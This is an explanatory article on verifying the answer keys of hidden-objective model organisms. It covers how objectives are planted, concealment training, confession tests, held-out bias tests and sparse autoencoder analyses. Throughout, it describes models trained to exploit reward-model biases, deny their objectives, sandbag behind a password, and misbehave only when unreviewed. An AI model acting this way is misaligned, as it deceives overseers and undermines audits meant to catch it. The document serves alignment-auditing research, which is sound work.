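# Using interpretability tools to verify the answer key of a hidden-objective model

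## What is the answer key of a hidden-objective model, and why look inside to check it?

A hidden-objective model is a language model that researchers have trained to pursue an objective that they know but the model does not admit to. It is one kind of model organism, which in AI safety research means a model trained to show a chosen undesired trait so that people can study the trait or test methods for finding it.

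Developers run alignment audits to find out whether a model has aims that nobody intended. On an ordinary model, nobody can tell how well the auditors did. If they report nothing, there may have been nothing to find, or they may have missed it. Anthropic wrote in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) that human audits take time and are hard to validate. Researchers build model organisms to solve the second problem. They know which aims they trained into the model, so they can check the auditors' findings. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own pre-release audit this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that had been trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign ones. A hidden-objective model is a harder test because, unlike those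 saboteurs, it has been trained to conceal its aim.

The planted objective is the objective that the builders meant to train into the model. The answer key is their written statement of that objective, and every audit score depends on the statement being right.

### How an audit is scored

In the early auditing games, the auditors were people. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective in 2025, and three of them found it. But human auditors are scarce, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the game, so most auditors are now language models.

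*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, shows how the scoring now works. The auditor is a language model that can chat with the target and may also have one extra tool. Its instructions state that a behaviour has been planted and that its job is to identify it. It investigates until it has generated 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then narrows its findings to ten predictions. A second language model compares these with the builders' description of the planted behaviour and judges whether any of them captures it, under instructions to reject vague or general answers. The builders run this 16 times for each target and each choice of tool, and the tool's score is the share of runs that succeed.

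In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) also used an auditor who did not know the answer and a judge who did, but their judge gave a grade from 1 to 5.

The AuditBench judge compares the auditor's guess with the answer key, without questioning the target model. It therefore gives no credit for correctly describing something the builders did not write down, and full credit for a guess that matches a mistaken key. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues concede a mild version of this problem. They did not remove the starting model's existing oddities, so an auditor may report a real fault that isn't the planted one.

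### How builders plant an objective and train the model to hide it

Builders usually start with a finished chat model and fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. In synthetic document fine-tuning, these texts are invented documents that describe the trait. For AuditBench, the builders generated 40,000 documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4 and evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour. They later told the trained model that it was PRISM-4.

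Transcript distillation trains a model on conversations that display the trait, generated by another language model instructed to act the part. AuditBench used 3,000 such conversations per behaviour and mixed in 3,000 ordinary ones so that the model would otherwise behave normally.

Another method is preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Training makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce target responses. Builders also combine methods. The replication team, for example, trained first on documents and then on preference pairs.

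After this training, a model will often describe its planted behaviour to anyone who asks, which leaves little to audit. AuditBench addressed this with concealment training. It used an automated pipeline to find prompts that made the model confess, had a language model rewrite the answers without the confession, and trained the target model on the rewritten answers. A stricter variant also trained the target away from the original confessions.

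Once the builders have trained a model to deny its objective, even they can no longer learn much about that objective by asking the model.

### What the builders claim when they write a key

"This model pursues X" can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence. A recipe example shows this. The replication team planted a list of supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. The team suggested testing for it with requests for recipes such as hummus, Caesar salad dressing and a martini.

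Suppose a builder simplifies this to chocolate alone. She wants a model that seeks high scores from whatever grades it. She trains it on documents about graders who like chocolate, and on conversations in which an assistant adds chocolate to everything. She might then claim any of the following.

- The training-data claim: the texts she used describe graders who reward chocolate and show an assistant supplying it. She can confirm this by reading her own files.
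- The behaviour claim: the finished model does add chocolate. She can confirm this by asking for a hundred recipes and counting. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, call the resulting fraction the quirk expression rate, the share of responses that show the planted behaviour on prompts meant to trigger it.
- The pursuit claim: the model adds chocolate because it is seeking a high score. If that is so, the objective should also guide the model in situations that the training did not cover, and researchers then say that the model has internalised it.

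The training-data claim can be true while the pursuit claim is false. The model may have learned only that recipes contain chocolate, a habit that has nothing to do with graders. On the hundred test recipes, the habitual model and the score-seeking model might give identical answers, so the behaviour claim would be true of both. If someone mentions that the graders have changed their minds and now mark chocolate down, the score-seeking model should stop adding it, while the habitual model should continue. (A real test would need more care, since a model might leave chocolate out merely because the prompt made it sound unwelcome.) Training can also be too weak, in which case the model writes ordinary recipes even though the training-data claim is still true.

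An auditor's score depends on which claim the builder writes into the key. Suppose an auditor reports that the model puts chocolate in recipes where it does not belong. The report is a success if the key describes this behaviour, but a strict judge should mark it as a failure if the key is "seeks high scores from its graders". Yet if the model has only this habit and does not seek high scores, the auditor has described it correctly and the key is wrong.

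Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make a similar distinction for deception. One of their cases is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. Its answers mislead Alice, but most likely because it was trained to respond to her name that way, not because it is trying to make her believe something. Calling it a strategic deceiver requires claims about its beliefs and goals. Smith et al. think such claims are difficult to establish at best, and that for current language models there may be no determinate answer. If there is none, some pursuit claims are neither true nor false, so no tool will settle them.

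Published answer keys sometimes mix claims about what a model does with claims about what it wants. Most of the short descriptions in AuditBench are about behaviour. For example, one model always flatters the user, and another hardcodes test cases for impossible programming problems. But the "Emotional Bond" model is described as secretly wanting the user to become attached to it, and the "Animal Welfare" model as caring strongly about animals. For all 14 descriptions, the builders' main evidence comes from putting each model through 50 scenarios and counting how often a classifier found the behaviour in the response. This is good evidence that a model steers conversations towards emotional connection, but much weaker evidence that it wants anything.

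Builders commonly verify only a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues tabulated what eleven earlier projects had measured about their model organisms, and the only measurement all eleven reported was how often the target behaviour appeared. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of publicly released models and found, for most families, only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were nominally lying about. They attribute this to the builders having verified only the behaviour. However, most of these models were meant for testing auditing methods, and some of those tests need only an answer key about behaviour.

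### The tools for looking inside

A behavioural check of the key uses only the model's outputs. As the recipe case shows, it cannot distinguish two models that behave the same way on every prompt the builder tries. An internal check reads or alters the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer and token while processing text. This check could distinguish the two if the score-seeking model computes something about graders while writing the recipe and the habitual one does not.

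This assumes that a model's objective is represented inside it in a form we can read. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* discusses this assumption as "simple correspondence". Refusal is the favourable precedent, since researchers have found a direction in the activations that reliably makes a model decline a request. Whether the same is true of objectives is an open question, and the essay says that we would be lucky if it were and should not count on it.

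Builders and auditors draw on much the same set of instruments.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. It needs labelled examples and can detect only the property they label. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) states that a linear probe can test whether a model has a misaligned objective but cannot reveal what that objective is.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, so one might be labeled "baking" and another "exam results".

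The activation difference is the fine-tuned model's activations minus the starting model's activations on the same text. It isolates what the fine-tuning changed.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change what it does, whereas the other tools only read the model's internals. Minder and colleagues steered a cat-loving model with its own activation difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The reply turned to cat coffee.

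An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle names the word when given that model's activations. It is not reliable, though, and was right 21% of the time across all the secret-word models, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that its successes are also hard to interpret, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader could.

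### When the checking tool is also the tool under test

The interpretability tools a builder might use to confirm a pursuit claim are very often the same ones the finished model is meant to test. The AuditBench auditor can receive SAE features, steering vectors or an activation oracle. The replication team cited an SAE feature as a sign that their model had internally connected its biases, and in the same post encouraged others to test interpretability methods on that model.

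Suppose the builder of the chocolate model makes a dozen versions and keeps only those in which an SAE feature about grading is active whenever chocolate appears. An auditor with an SAE will then do well on the remaining models, partly because the builder discarded the ones on which the auditor would have found nothing. A rival tool that could have detected score-seeking in the discarded versions is never tested on them.

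The distortion can also run the other way. Wang and colleagues consider a model organism worse if a tool that reads activation differences easily finds words related to the training objective, because this makes the auditor's job unrealistically easy. That is a reasonable concern, but a builder who selected models by this standard would lower the later scores of tools that read activation differences.

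Cooney and colleagues describe the general form of this difficulty for lie detectors. They define a lie as an assertion that the model believes to be false, so whoever builds the test has to prove that the model holds the contrary belief, which is already a form of lie detection. Builders can therefore supply only models whose lies somebody can detect in some setting, which biases the evaluation towards detectable lies. Cooney and colleagues verified their own models' beliefs by reading the reasoning that the models write before answering, and they acknowledge that this favours any detector that reads the same reasoning.

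## What do builders know about the planted objective before they look inside?

Before builders look inside a model, they have its training data and can watch what it does. The open replication of the auditing game model shows how much they can learn from these, because its builders released the data and ran several behavioural tests. According to their answer key, the model seeks high scores from reward models and hides that it does so.

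### How the replication team trained the model

Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and trained it in three stages.

In the first stage, they trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. The documents share a fictional background, which Sheshadri and colleagues reprint in AuditBench. In it, Oxford researchers have found that reward models throughout the AI industry give high scores to things people do not want, and that language models have learned to exploit these errors. The documents therefore covered both what reward models score highly and how language models behave.

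The second stage was preference training with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For each prompt, the team sampled six responses from the partly trained model. For four of the six, they told the model to maximise the reward model's score and began its private planning for it with text about exploiting the biases. They then discarded the planning and kept the answer. A classifier counted how many of the applicable biases each answer used. The team paired the two answers with the highest counts with the two with the lowest, and trained the model to prefer the answers with the higher counts.

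The team held five biases out of this stage by discarding every example in which one of them applied or appeared, which left 46 to train on. That makes 51 biases in total, but Sheshadri and colleagues also use the figure 52 and don't explain the difference.

The third stage was concealment training, again with DPO. Anthropic's Claude played an interrogator trying to make the model reveal its objective. The team sampled the model's answers with and without an instruction to lie about reward models, and trained it towards the answers that did not reveal the objective. Afterwards the model almost never admitted to having the objective, even to an interrogator who already knew about it.

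### The test on held-out biases

The team tested ten biases: the five held-out ones and five of the 46 trained ones. For each, Claude wrote about 100 questions on which using the bias would be plainly out of place. For example, one supposed bias is that reward models score responses about sports higher if they ask for the user's favourite teams, so a suitable question is one about the diameter of a basketball. A language model then judged whether each response used the bias.

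Preference training raised the use of both the trained and the held-out biases, and concealment training left that use in place.

This is still a useful test, even though the documents had already described all the biases to the model. Only the preference pairs rewarded the model for acting on the biases, and the team had tried to keep the five held-out biases out of those pairs. If the pairs had merely strengthened 46 separate habits, they would not be expected to strengthen the other five. The model seems to have learned something more general, and the 46 biases are connected to the other five because the same documents describe them all.

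The test has weaknesses, though. It covers only five biases, which is a small sample. The team also used the same classifier instructions to choose the training pairs and to score the test, so training may have favoured whatever this classifier counts as a bias. And some of the biases are dislikes, which the classifier counts as used when a reply leaves out the disliked thing. A reply to a health question that doesn't recommend a doctor would count, even if the model left the recommendation out for some other reason.

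The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers. The model then used the trained biases more, but it used the held-out ones less than it had after training on the documents alone. The team found this surprising and suggested that an imperfect filter might explain it.

If chocolate is a held-out bias, for example, and the classifier misses that a prompt calls for a recipe, the example stays in the data. Its answer contains no chocolate, because the filter is good at catching answers that do. Supervised fine-tuning on that answer teaches the model to leave chocolate out of recipes. DPO trains on the difference between two answers, so if neither contains chocolate, the model learns nothing about chocolate from the pair. It learns only that the better answer used more of the biases that applied.

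Sheshadri and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. If it is right, a leak in the data can cause a poor result on held-out biases, so a builder who sees such a result should not immediately conclude that the objective is missing. But it would also mean that a few stray examples were enough to teach the supervised model an exception. That is easier to explain if the model was learning which habits to show than if it was pursuing high scores and had learned that chocolate earns them.

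### Three keys that fit much of the same behaviour

The held-out test counts against a key that lists 46 unconnected habits. It leaves at least three others.

- The reward-model key: the model pursues whatever it believes reward models favour. This is the key that the builders wrote.
- The document-habits key: the model acts out the habits that the documents attribute to language models. Preference training made it more like the models it had read about, and who rewards those habits makes no difference to it.
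- The any-preference key: the model goes along with any preference it has come across, whoever holds it.

All three predict that the model will use the held-out biases. To tell the three apart, a builder has to invent a preference that appears in none of the documents and vary who holds it.

| Key | Held-out bias from the documents | New preference, held by reward models | Same new preference, held by someone else |
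|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model | Uses it | Uses it | Ignores it |
| Document-habits | Uses it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Any-preference | Uses it | Uses it | Uses it |

Sheshadri and colleagues ran such a test. They showed the model several news articles, one of which revealed a preference for, say, bullet points, then asked about a different article and checked whether the reply used bullet points. In some versions the preference belonged to reward models, and in others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. Both versions are needed because reading about bullet points could itself make a model more likely to use them. That effect should be about the same whoever likes bullet points, so only the difference in bullet-point use between the versions is evidence for the reward-model key.

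In the original model organism, a Haiku model (one of Anthropic's small Claude models), the gap grew by 11 percentage points during training. In the Llama replication it grew only a little, and the confidence intervals for reward models largely overlapped with those for the other parties.

The one test designed to single out reward models gave a clear result for Haiku and almost none for Llama. The replication team still says the Llama model internalised its objective. The held-out biases support the weaker claim that the model generalises across the biases in its documents. An auditor who reported that this model had picked up a set of odd habits from texts about AI would fail against the official answer key, even though the behavioural results don't show that the report is wrong.

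The Llama result doesn't refute the official key either. Nothing in the team's description of the test suggests that they told the model a reward model would score its reply, and a model might seek high scores only when it expects to be scored. The Llama model may also have missed a remark in one of several articles. The Haiku result can't settle the question, because that model's builders used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the replication used DPO.

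An independent researcher has since tried a more direct version on the replicated model, though his experiment has not been peer reviewed. He explicitly stated one of five new preferences, such as mentioning historical figures, at the top of each prompt and attributed it to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. He used three questions and sampled each prompt 50 times, for a total of 2,250 responses. The model complied 80.0% of the time when the preference was attributed to reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers.

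These figures support the any-preference key, but only weakly. The experiment did not test prompts that stated no preference, so nobody knows how many responses would have passed anyway. Many might have, because the scoring used simple keyword rules. The rule for historical figures accepted any response containing the digits 16, 17 or 18, so a bread recipe with an oven temperature of 180 degrees would have counted as mentioning one. The rule for hedging language accepted any response containing the word "might". Such loose rules could hide a real difference between the three groups.

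The researcher also did not run the untrained Llama for comparison, and it might comply just as often. Chat models learn to follow instructions, and "our reward models prefer bullet points" reads much like an instruction when placed directly above a question. The replication team's test was better designed in this respect because it put the preference inside an article unrelated to the question.

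### Confessions as evidence

Builders can also gather behavioural evidence by asking the model about its objective, but only before concealment training. The replication team ran 100 interrogations of the model after each training stage and counted how often it mentioned reward model biases. It mentioned them readily before concealment training, and the team concludes that the model has knowledge of its objective.

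However, the version that had only read the documents also confessed. Nobody had yet trained it to act on the biases, so it may have been only recalling what it had read. The team's sample confession also reads like recall. The interrogator asks why the model gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds. The model blames biases in reward models, alludes to the Oxford study, and calls the habit common among AI language models. It answers no when asked whether it has an internal rule about this.

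The same reply counts against the reward-model key. One of the biases in the documents is that reward models give extremely low scores to responses admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. The model mentions this bias while making such an admission. If it were pursuing high scores, it would have had a reason to keep quiet before anyone trained it to. Its pursuit of scores may have been real but given way under persistent questioning. Still, the builders had to train the model to keep quiet, which the planted objective and the documents together should already have made it do.

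Builders can still get some answers from the model after concealment training. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on to a model's weights that makes fine-tuned versions of the model describe what they have learned. They attached it to the finished replication model and asked 100 general questions. The model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 biases, 15 trained and one held out, compared with two without the add-on. None of them stated that the model was optimising for reward model scores.

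Shenoy and colleagues conclude that their method can bring out many of a model's behaviours, but not necessarily the root cause. Someone who favours the document-habits key would say that there was no such root cause to report. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers had trained the add-on to report a single behaviour per model, mostly quirks and roles. It had little training in naming an aim that ties dozens of behaviours together.

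### The checks in AuditBench

AuditBench relies mainly on 50 scenarios per model. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model write scenarios that should bring out the behaviour, then ran them as short conversations. The classifier scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as showing the behaviour. They also measured how often Llama showed each behaviour without any training, because an ordinary chat model may already have a trait like flattery. All the trained models showed their behaviour more than untrained Llama, even after concealment training.

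This shows that training had an effect in the intended direction. It is weaker evidence of how far the effect generalizes, because the builders generated the test scenarios with the same pipeline they had used for the training conversations. For models that learned from those conversations, the test therefore closely resembles training. The test is less familiar at first to models that learned from documents, but the builders also added 1,000 conversations displaying the behaviour to the concealment training, so these models had seen demonstrations too by the end.

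Every test scenario was also one in which the behaviour should appear. Wang and colleagues call a high rate on such prompts necessary but not sufficient, because a model may have learned to produce the behaviour all the time. They measure the rate both on prompts that contain the trigger and on otherwise identical prompts without it. For example, one of their models has a planted bias towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. They want it to choose that diagnosis often when the case description says the patient is a woman, and rarely when they remove that detail.

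Several AuditBench keys need this second measurement. The "Contextual Optimism" model is supposed to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and to behave normally with everyone else. If it praised everyone, it would still do well on 50 scenarios featuring Anthropic researchers. The key would be wrong about the most interesting part of the behaviour, and an auditor who correctly reported that the model praises everyone might get no credit.

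Outside researchers have found that some of the planted behaviours are weak. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, all built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, to find ones that clearly showed their behaviour. Under criteria fixed in advance, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be more than 20 points above the untrained model. Seven models passed. The other six may still have the behaviour to some degree, since this standard is stricter than beating the untrained model, and different prompts can give different rates. But an auditor scored on those six may seldom see the behaviour.

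The same researchers show that ordinary prompting can miss planted misbehavior. They trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses, and five matching models to always behave well. They tried ten standard attacks on each model, such as writing part of its response for it or asking it to speak as another character. Under these attacks, the misbehaving models showed signs of misbehavior no more often than the well-behaved ones.

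A little more training did separate the two kinds of model. Kane and colleagues trained both on blatant examples of the bad behaviour, while allowing only a small fraction of the weights to change, and the models that already had the behaviour took it up more strongly. Builders don't need this method to bring out the behaviour they planted, because they know its triggers, but it could help them look for a behaviour that they suspect and cannot trigger. However, it measures how easily a model takes up a behaviour, which is no closer to showing what objective the model is pursuing.

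Training can also produce behaviour that isn't in the answer key. The AuditBench builders scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behaviour and found that some models continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. The cause was a mistake in the data for the stricter form of concealment training. On average, 11.2% of the training examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The builders corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. On a small targeted test of the worst affected model, the rate fell from 66.3% to 0.6% of responses. The scan needed no access to the models' internals, and it worked because the builders were looking for behaviour they hadn't planted.

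Like the replication team, the builders treat early confessions as a sign of successful planting, reasoning that a model which confesses is aware of its hidden behaviour. Before concealment training, all the models trained on documents confessed often, but most of those trained on conversations did not confess reliably. Confession was thus most common where the training texts had stated the behaviour in words, which is where recall of those texts best explains it. The builders also have evidence that admissions can be false, since models they steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have.

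### What behaviour leaves undecided

Better behavioural tests could still narrow the choice between answer keys. A builder could give the replication model the test from the recipe example, in which the graders change their minds, or tell it that no reward model will see its reply. The builder could then compare its responses with those of untrained Llama.

But even a perfect result would not show whether the model pursues high scores or plays the part of a language model that does. The documents describe such language models at length, and a model playing the part consistently would exploit new biases and respond to reversals just as one that really pursued high scores would. The AuditBench builders describe their training as teaching Llama to roleplay as PRISM-4, the name they give it in the test prompt. For the "Animal Welfare" model, the descriptions "cares strongly about animal welfare"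 and "acts as PRISM-4 would, according to its training texts" predict the same replies whenever that prompt is present.

When an answer key attributes a motive to a model, it matters whether the model has that motive or is playing a role, because a role can end once the prompt that calls for it is gone, while a motive might persist. The remaining place to look is the model's activations, where the replication team used a sparse autoencoder to search for a trace of the objective.

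## How have sparse autoencoder features been used to confirm a planted objective?

The replication team searched for its planted objective with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that another group had trained on the original Llama and on ordinary chat. They found a feature that is active when the model uses several different biases, and took this as a sign that the model had connected them. How strongly this supports the answer key depends on how an SAE learns its features and how people interpret them.

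### How an SAE produces features, and how features get labels

Let $x$ be the activations at one layer for one token, written as a list of numbers. An SAE computes from $x$ a second, usually longer list $f(x)$, with one number per feature, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the two steps as follows:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

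The first line is the encoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The result, $f(x)$, is called the sparse code because most of its entries are zero. The second line is the decoder. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_d$, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise this loss over a dataset $X$ of activations:

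$$L = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left( \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert \right)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in the features. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. The penalty includes the length of each feature's direction, $\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert$, because training could otherwise make the penalty negligible by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

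Researchers hope that limiting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a few features per token will produce features that each match a human concept. This often happens, although nothing in the training loss rewards it.

The replication team's SAE came from the interpretability company Goodfire, which based it on Anthropic's design. It reads layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and has 65,536 features. Goodfire reports that about 121 of them are active on a typical token. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) caution that the SAE captures only a fraction of what the model computes. They also removed about 3.5% of the features before release because they were never active or concerned harmful content, so a builder who planted a violent objective might not find a feature for it.

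A language model usually writes each feature's label from the passages on which the feature is most active. The website Neuronpedia displays features of the Goodfire SAE using 10,000 chat prompts, and a small Gemini model has labelled one feature "measurement and version updates". Labelling can fail, as with another feature whose label field contains the labelling model's reasoning about what to write. Even a good label describes only the texts on which the feature was most active in the original Llama, and it isn't updated if fine-tuning changes when the feature is active.

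### The feature that was active across several biases

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the finished model on all the prompts in their preference data. For each prompt, they recorded the SAE features only at the token that marks the assistant's turn, when the model has processed the user's message but generated none of its reply. They added up each feature's activation across all the prompts and looked at the 20 features with the highest totals.

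Sparse autoencoder feature 30277 was active in chat transcripts on the words where the model exploited a bias, such as when it put a country's population in parentheses, wrote needless decimal places, recommended films or urged the user to vote. It was also active in the invented training documents where they mentioned the Oxford study or described a bias. The team, which calls the planted objective "reward model sycophancy", concluded that "the model has internally connected bias exploitation to the reward model sycophancy concepts" it had learned in training.

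They then checked what feature 30277 does in the original Llama and found that it has several meanings. It is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms and discussions of technology, and also on text about machine learning. *Position* (2025), which introduces SAEs and argues for how to use them, defines a feature as interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. Feature 30277 did not meet that definition before the fine-tuning.

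Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this feature's connection to machine learning may explain why it came to be associated with the biases. But the connection also explains part of their evidence more simply. The training documents are about machine learning, so a feature already active on such text would probably be active on them even if the model had learned nothing. Decimal places and population figures might also count as technical text. Film recommendations and appeals to vote are harder to explain this way, so they are better evidence for the team's interpretation.

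The obvious test is to run the original Llama on the same transcripts and documents. If feature 30277 is just as active there, its activity comes from the text rather than the training. The team reports the feature's activity in the original model only on ordinary chats. Szablewski and colleagues build this comparison into their own SAE analysis. They rank features both by how active they are and by how much their activity has risen since fine-tuning, and they give the starting model's scores for reference.

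Rates would also help, but the team gives only examples. They don't report how many of the biases the feature responds to, or how often it is active when the model is using none of them. They found the feature by looking through 20 candidates for something interesting, so the pattern is more likely to be a coincidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

If the feature passed all these tests, it would be evidence against a key that lists 46 unconnected habits, as the held-out biases already are. But it would not favour the reward-model key over the document-habits key, because a feature that meant "the odd habits in the training documents" would be active in all the same places as one that meant "things that earn a high score". To support the reward-model key, the feature would have to respond to who is doing the scoring, and nobody has reported testing that.

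Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, and say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team. They had an advantage that auditors lack. They knew the biases, so they could recognise them in the passages where the feature was active. An auditor would see a feature associated with chemistry and technology, and might well move on to the next one. (The question has practical importance, since the AuditBench auditors of Sheshadri and colleagues can be given features from this same SAE.)

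*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a search with better comparisons. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The builders made a sandbagging model called Cedar from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with a password that unlocks its full performance. They found that a feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was significantly more active in Cedar on evaluations than on ordinary chat. The difference was clearest when they compared Cedar with its unlocked version and with the original Llama.

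These comparisons rule out more than the replication's analysis does. If the test questions alone had activated the feature, it should have been about equally active in the original Llama. If fine-tuning had made the feature more active on every test, unlocking Cedar should have made little difference. Even so, the paper describes such features as weak evidence that a model is knowingly making errors or withholding its true performance. The research team remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped the auditors, who had not used them.

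### Comparing concealment with confession

The independent researcher who tested whether the replicated model favours reward models' preferences also studied the model with the Goodfire SAE. He looked for features that distinguish replies in which the model hides its objective from replies in which it admits it. This work has not been peer reviewed either.

He used 3,573 pairs of replies from the team's concealment training data. Each pair has one concealing and one confessing reply to the same prompt. He ran each reply through the finished model without its prompt, averaged the layer-50 activations over the reply's tokens, and passed the average through the SAE. He then tested each of the 65,536 features for a difference between the two kinds of reply and reported 43 as significant, all more active in the concealing replies.

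Testing this many features calls for a strict threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone could produce about 3,300 false positives. He therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

He lists five examples of features that pass, but one of them, feature 4028, has a p-value of $4.47 \times 10^{-6}$, nearly six times the cutoff. He also describes his tests as paired, while his code runs tests for independent samples, as he acknowledged in a later post. Paired tests might well have found more features, because they look at the difference within each pair, which removes much of the variation that comes from the prompts. Some of the other p-values are extremely small, so these errors don't make the whole result an accident, but the count of 43 should not be treated as exact.

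Averaging the activations before encoding them is a more serious limitation. Suppose that, before ReLU, a feature has a value of 5 on one token of a ten-token reply and −1 on the other nine. The SAE would normally show the feature as active on that one token. But the average of the ten values is −0.4, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature looks inactive. The method can therefore miss features that are active on only a few words, which matters because a model's decision to hide something could be brief.

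When the researcher included the whole conversation in the average, the difference between the two kinds of reply vanished. He took this to mean that the pattern is confined to the reply, though averaging in a long shared text would weaken any difference. He also ran the analysis on the team's preference data, in which the replies differ in how many biases they use. The concealment features showed no difference there, so they do not also mark the use of biases, which is the behaviour that the planted objective is supposed to explain.

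### The same replies, read by untrained Llama

The two kinds of reply differ in their words as well as their honesty. When the team sampled the concealing replies, they instructed the model never to mention reward models or studies about AI, and to pass off any quirk as harmless. The confessing replies discuss what this instruction forbids. Any language model would have different activations when processing the two kinds of reply, simply because their content differs.

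The researcher's descriptions of the features also suggest this. Feature 53054 is most active on replies that start with something like "That's an excellent question" and then drift into generalities. Feature 6725 is most active on stock phrases about being an AI language model designed to help.

To find out how much of the effect came from training, he repeated the analysis on the original Llama and later did the same for the versions saved after each training stage. The table shows the gap for four features, where the gap is the average activation on concealing replies minus the average on confessing ones.

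| Feature | Original Llama | After documents | After preference training | After concealment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The original Llama had no planted objective to conceal, so any gap it shows must come from the texts. On feature 53054, its gap is half as large as the finished model's. The researcher had listed feature 57634, which is not among the 43, as a weaker, repeatable sign of concealment. On that feature, the original Llama's gap is larger than the finished model's. Someone who looked only at the finished model would have counted both features as signs of hidden knowledge.

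Subtracting the original Llama's gap from the finished model's gives an estimate of how training changed the gap. The estimate is 0.0198 for feature 53054, 0.0107 for feature 6725 and 0.0168 for feature 33404. For feature 57634 it is −0.0112, so overall, training made that feature a weaker sign of concealment.

This problem also affects features unrelated to concealment. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that seemed to detect reasoning, taking the top 100 candidates for each combination of model, layer and dataset. Adding particular tokens to a text was enough to make between 45% and 90% of the candidates significantly more active, depending on the combination. A builder could test feature 53054 in the same way, by adding "That's an excellent question" to sincere replies and checking whether the feature activates.

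Even the part of the gap that training added may not come from a planted objective. The researcher measured it on the same pairs that the team had used for concealment training, so a feature could just mark text that the model has learned to produce. Replies from outside the training data would be a fairer test. It would also help to give an ordinary Llama the concealment training alone. That model would have no planted objective, so any features it shared with the replication model could not be evidence of one.

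### When the concealment features appear

The values across training stages help separate concealment from the objective it is supposed to hide. After preference training, the replication model already used the biases, including the held-out ones, but features 53054 and 6725 showed almost no gap at that stage. Their gaps are large only after concealment training, so these two features are poor candidates for the objective itself.

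The researcher thinks that after training on the documents, the model has a crude tendency to hide, which shows up in feature 33404. He thinks preference training mostly suppresses this tendency, and concealment training then instills more polished ways of deflecting questions.

The progression is less consistent once the original Llama is included. The original Llama already had a gap of 0.0200 on feature 53054, so the gap predates concealment training. It vanished after training on the documents and returned twice as large after concealment training. The gap on feature 57634 changed sign twice. The supposed impulse to hide was also strongest in the version trained only on the documents, which confessed readily under interrogation. Perhaps training on the documents changed how the model processes any text about reward models, which would alter its activations on the confessions. This is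 hard to determine from four features with no direct test of what any of them does.

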